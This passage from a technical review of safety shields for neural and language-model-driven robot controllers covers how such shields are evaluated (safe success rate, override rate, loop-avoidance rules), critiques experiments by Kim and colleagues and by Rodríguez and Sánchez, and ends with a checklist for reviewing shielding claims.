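| Hashimoto and colleagues | continuous, evaluated on a grid | *N* steps, with a stated confidence |
| Brorholt and colleagues | finite, with known possible transitions | nothing, with the default estimator |
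| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | continuous | expected cost, up to the critic's error |

Only the error margins and the critic work on continuous states without a grid or a finite model. Boolean abstraction produces a finite game, but its reactions lack the probabilities that the robust shields need. In the integer example, one reaction covers every *x* up to 8. If *x* changes by at most 3 per step, it can reach 10 from 8 but not from −50, so no single probability describes the move from this reaction to the next. An interval of probabilities could cover both cases, but it might be so wide that no shield exists. Splitting the reaction into smaller ranges would narrow the interval but enlarge the game, as smaller cells do in a grid.

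The shield would also need to store a risk budget. The winning region records only whether the system can still win, so a combined method would have to compute the lowest achievable risk for each state and divide the budget among the possible next reactions. None of these papers does this for LTL modulo theories.

For sensor errors, designers can already use a simpler combination, building an ordinary shield on the assumption that the error never exceeds 0.2 m and separately limiting the chance that this assumption fails. If each reading has at most a 1 in 10 million chance of a larger error, the chance of at least one such error in an hour at 50 Hz, or 180,000 readings, is at most 1.8%. This bound holds even if errors come in clusters. Confirming the 1 in 10 million figure is harder. At 95% confidence, it takes about 30 million independent readings without a large error, which is about a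 week of continuous operation at 50 Hz. However, successive readings aren't independent, and a week of readings in sunshine doesn't show how often large errors occur in fog.

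## Judging the results on neural controllers

A shield that never lets a robot move prevents every collision with a wall but makes the robot useless. Besides violations, an evaluation should therefore report how often the shield overrode the policy, how often the machine finished its task, how long the shield took per step, and whether anyone proved the requirement realizable.

### Counting safe successes

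*SafeStage* (2026), a test suite for robot arms that follow instructions, notes that a policy can have a low violation rate because it rarely acts or because it fails before the dangerous part of the task. Its main measure is the *safe success rate*, the share of runs that complete the task without a violation.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) shows why this matters. With its shield, a robot arm working near moving hazards completed its task in 61.4% of runs, compared with 62.9% without, so the success rate hardly changed. Combining this rate with the published rates for collisions and safe successes gives a fuller picture:

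| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, no collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Finished, with a collision | 33.6% | 11.0% |
| Unfinished, with a collision | 32.0% | 16.3% |
| Unfinished, no collision | 5.0% | 22.3% |

The shield made the arm much safer, but it also left far more runs safe but unfinished. With the shield, the arm still collided in 27.3% of runs, or 13.2% when only recorded contacts between the robot and the hazard counted.

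A robot can also stay safe by avoiding the task. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore reports an *engagement rate*, the share of runs in which the robot touches an object that matters for the task. *LEASH* (2026) classifies each run as harm, safe success, or safe but incomplete. A run in which harm occurs counts as harm even if the robot finished its task.

*Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) divides collisions by work done. Its safety score is

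1 / (1 + collisions / (parts collected + parts delivered))

Robots that move 100 parts with ten collisions score 0.91, while robots that move ten parts with two collisions score only 0.83. But this score doesn't help in judging a shield that prevents every collision, because it is then 1 even if the robots move only one part all day.

### Counting overrides

The usual measure of overrides is the *intervention rate*. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) computes the share of steps overridden in each episode and averages it over all episodes. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends tracking this rate with the success rate.

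The override rate depends on the policy as well as the shield, since a careful policy proposes few unsafe actions. It also doesn't separate necessary overrides from needless ones. The evaluator can separate them by checking each overridden proposal against the winning region, as in the five-step example in the section on building shields, where the controller-based shield changed three outputs and only one change was necessary. The rate doesn't reflect the size of the changes either, since a 1% speed reduction and an emergency stop each count as one override.

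### Safe but stuck

Suppose a robot's target lies behind a long wall, and the policy always drives straight towards the target. At the wall, the shield replaces the proposed velocity with the nearest safe one, which removes only the part pointing into the wall. The robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite the target. The whole proposed velocity then points into the wall, so the nearest safe velocity is zero, and the robot stays there forever without violating the safety requirement.

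Researchers who study barrier functions call such a point an *undesired equilibrium*. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies when these points arise, along with *limit cycles*, in which the machine repeats the same loop endlessly. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) simulates a system that has to get past a single round obstacle. From some starting points, the system stopped at the obstacle's edge. After the researchers trained the controller together with the barrier function, it reached its goal from every starting point they tried.

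A designer who can't retrain the policy can add a rule against repetition.

### A robot in an unknown room

Kim and colleagues tested such a rule on their simulated wheeled robot. The robot has to reach a target in a rectangular room, and its starting position, the target and the obstacles change in every episode. It receives readings from 23 lidar beams that cover the full circle, along with its own position and heading and the target's position. At the end of training, the unshielded policy succeeded in 98.1% of episodes and collided in 1.2%.

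The shield combines the rules for right turns and forward steps from the section on writing requirements with similar ones for left turns and driving backwards. For the forward rule, suppose the robot is 40 cm wide and its front is 15 cm ahead of the sensor. If a beam pointing straight ahead reads 60 cm, the robot must drive less than 45 cm. If a beam 30 degrees to the side reads 50 cm, the obstacle is 25 cm off the centre line, so the robot can pass it.

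The loop-avoidance rule uses a record of recent positions, headings and actions, each rounded to a cell. The shield blocks an action if the robot has recently taken an action from the same cell at the same place and heading. This rule can block too much. Before checking realizability, Kim and colleagues ran 500 episodes with each of nine settings and counted those in which the shield found no legal action:

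| Steps remembered | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

The setting with 100 steps and 30 cells never failed in these tests, but the realizability check showed that it could. A record of 100 actions can cover all 30 cells. Kim and colleagues then used 13 steps and 30 cells, which passed the check, although their text gives the two numbers in reverse order. A record of 13 actions leaves at least 17 cells free, but the collision rules may block some of those, so the designer still needs the check.

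Passing 500 episodes is weak evidence. If a fault never appears in *n* independent runs, its rate may still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 0.6% for 500 episodes.

### What each rule contributed

Kim and colleagues tested five policies: two fully trained experts, two moderate policies from an earlier stage of training, and an expert without its lidar readings, which is the dangerous policy from the section on writing requirements. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, then the percentage that ended in a collision. Each pair comes from 500 runs.

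| Policy | No shield | Collision rules | Loop rule added | Nearest turn added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Expert without lidar | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The experts' unshielded success rates are about ten percentage points below the 98.1% from training. These lower rates are the right baseline for the shielded results, because comparing those results with 98.1% would make the shield appear to reduce success.

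For the four policies with lidar, the collision rules turned crashes into unfinished runs. Expert A's collisions fell from 3% to zero, but its success rate stayed at 87%. Adding the loop rule raised success by two or three percentage points for each of these policies. Any one of these gains could be chance, since three points is only about 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent, but the improvement in all four makes a real effect more likely.

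The loop rule doesn't guarantee that the robot arrives. It remembers 13 steps, so the robot can still repeat a longer loop.

In the last column, the shield chooses the legal action whose turn is closest to the proposed one. For the policy without lidar, this raised success from 47% to 69%. That policy can't detect obstacles but still has the target's location, so its proposed turns probably contain useful information that an arbitrary legal turn discards. Kim and colleagues call the additional effect small, which is true only for the policies with lidar.

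The remaining 1% of collisions come from gaps between the beams. Corsi and colleagues, who used a similar navigation task in their work on verification-guided shielding, also say that their requirements may not cover every possible collision.

### Four agents crossing an arena

In Kim and colleagues' other trial, four simulated agents must reach targets on the opposite side of an arena while keeping a minimum distance from one another. Without a shield, the four tested policies succeeded in 53 to 66% of runs, and all other runs ended in a collision. With the shield, no run ended in a collision and success rose to between 93 and 97%.

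The shield was given the exact positions of all the agents, so it had no blind spots like those between lidar beams. The trial therefore shows that the method can handle several moving agents when the model and the measurements are accurate.

The rise in success is less informative than it looks. The policies had never learned to avoid collisions, and a single collision ended the run as a failure, so almost any working collision shield would have raised the success rate. A comparison with policies trained with a penalty for collisions would better show what the shield adds.

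### A four-legged robot commanded in words

*SafeTap*, which Rodríguez and Sánchez presented at the KR conference in 2026, applies a shield to a robot commanded through a language model. A person might write "trot slowly and turn left", and the language model translates this into a 17-bit action, which the shield checks. The design follows SayTap, an earlier system in which a language model controlled a real four-legged robot by choosing which feet touch the ground.

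The sensor input has 20 bits. The table shows how both are divided.

| Action | Bits | Sensor input | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feet on the ground now | 4 | Terrain: flat, rocky, slippery or soft | 2 |
| Feet on the ground next | 4 | Slope | 5 |
| Gait: walk, trot, pace or gallop | 2 | Closeness of obstacles | 4 |
| Speed, from 0 to 15 | 4 | Wind | 4 |
| Turn left or right | 1 | Battery level | 4 |
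| Crouch | 1 | External disturbance | 1 |
| Jump | 1 | | |

A rule such as "no galloping on steep slopes" compares parts of these numbers:

always (slope > 8 → gait ≠ gallop)

Another rule forbids jumping when the battery level is below 2. The encoding also restricts what the robot can do. For example, a single bit for turning can represent left or right, but not going straight.

Rodríguez and Sánchez simulated four versions of the robot: a light indoor model, a standard research model, one for heavy loads and one for rough terrain. Each version ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second. At each step, the simulator had a 5% chance of drawing a new terrain type and a 2% chance of starting a disturbance. The slope changed by at most two levels per step.

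The commands came from either a person or a planner, which was another language model. In some tests, a third model explained each correction to the planner. The table shows the total violations over all 480 scenarios.

| Source of commands | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 495 | 0 |
| Planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations | 356 | 0 |

Without the shield, the planner committed about one violation per 20-second scenario. The explanations reduced violations by 36%, but only the shield eliminated them.

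The shield took 0.095 ms per step on average, less than 0.5% of the 20 ms available. This is plausible because the shield uses a stored table and stored functions instead of a solver.

### Why the zeros were expected

The simulator produced the terrain, slope and other readings in the encoding the requirement uses. The shield received these readings without error, and the robot executed the shield's output exactly. Under these conditions the correctness theorem implies zero violations of the safety rules, so a violation would have revealed a bug. The experiment is a useful test of the software, but it doesn't show whether "speed at most 3" keeps a real robot upright on ice.

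The simulator also never changed the slope by more than two levels per step, which is the limit the designer assumed in the requirement. Adding a few larger jumps would have shown what the shielded robot does when this assumption fails.

Counting falls would have tested the requirement itself. In a separate test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", Rodríguez and Sánchez counted 104 "instability events" without the shield. They don't report how many occurred with it, so the results don't show whether the shield made the robot more stable.

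One of the listed rules, that the robot must eventually walk after a disturbance, could not have contributed to the violation counts. It is a liveness requirement, so no run of 1,000 steps can violate it. A deadline of 25 steps, or half a second, would make it a safety rule that the experiment could test.

All these results come from simulation. Rodríguez and Sánchez wrote the simulator in Python with only a numerical library and display software, and they describe their work as a first step towards deployment. They are working on a physical robot and name sensor noise and foot contact among the remaining problems. Hardware tests are uncommon in the field. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found 47 studies of learning agents with provable safety, and only a handful included physical experiments.

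### Numbers that need explaining

Rodríguez and Sánchez report that the translation, done by Claude Sonnet 4.5, took 3.58 ms per step on average. Users normally reach this large model over the internet, where the connection alone can take longer than 3.58 ms. The average would make sense if the robot reused each command for many steps, but the paper describes a new command at every step. If a call took one second, for example, the robot would have to keep the same command for about 280 steps, or 5.6 seconds.

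The tests with human commands cover 480,000 steps, which would require a person to give 50 sentences a second for 160 minutes, so the commands must have been prepared in advance or reused. The timing table also leaves out the planner and the model that writes the explanations, although both are part of the control loop in some tests.

The override figures are hard to reconcile. In the test with odd commands, the shield overrode 7% of steps, and Rodríguez and Sánchez say this is only slightly more than with ordinary commands. In another test with the planner, it made 5.2 corrections per 10,000 steps, or about 0.05%. Counting a long series of overrides as one correction might explain the gap, but the paper doesn't define either measure.

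The robot's average speed in the test with odd commands fell from 10.95 to 7.08, a drop of 35%. Overriding 7% of steps can't directly cause such a drop, because even if every override had reduced the speed from 15 to 0, the average would have fallen by only about 1.1 levels. Either the language model proposed lower speeds in the shielded runs, or the shield changed more than 7% of steps.

None of the published tables shows how often the robot completed a task. A slower robot may be what the rules require on slippery ground, or it may be too slow to be useful, and we can't tell which from these results.

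### Checklist for reviewing a claim that a controller is shielded

1. **What exactly does the shield enforce?** Ask for the formulas, the units and the theory. Look for rules with "eventually", which a test of limited length can't check.
2. **Did anyone prove realizability?** The proof should cover the deployed settings and all the rules together. A long test without a failure doesn't replace it.
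3. **What does the proof assume?** List the limits on sensor errors, disturbances and braking, and ask how the developers measured them.
4. **What happens if an assumption fails?** The developers should have tested this on purpose and chosen a fallback action.
5. **Who decided what counts as a violation?** The test should count real harm, such as falls and collisions, separately from broken formulas. It should do so both with and without the shield.
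6. **How many independent runs were there?** For zero violations in *n* runs, use 3/*n* as a rough upper limit on the rate, unless a proof covers the tested conditions.
7. **Did the machine still do its job?** Look for the safe success rate and the share of safe but unfinished runs. Watch some of the unfinished runs for loops and standstills.
8. **How often did the shield intervene, and by how much?** The report should define an override and estimate how many were unnecessary.
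9. **Is the comparison fair?** The unshielded policy should have had a reasonable chance to learn to avoid the danger, and both versions should face the same scenarios.
10. **How long was the slowest step?** The time should include everything between the sensor reading and the motor command, measured on the machine's own processor.
11. **Has the shield run on the real machine?** If not, the result covers only the simulator.
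12. **What has changed since the tests?** A new sensor, a heavier load or weaker brakes can invalidate the model, even if the policy and the shield are the same.
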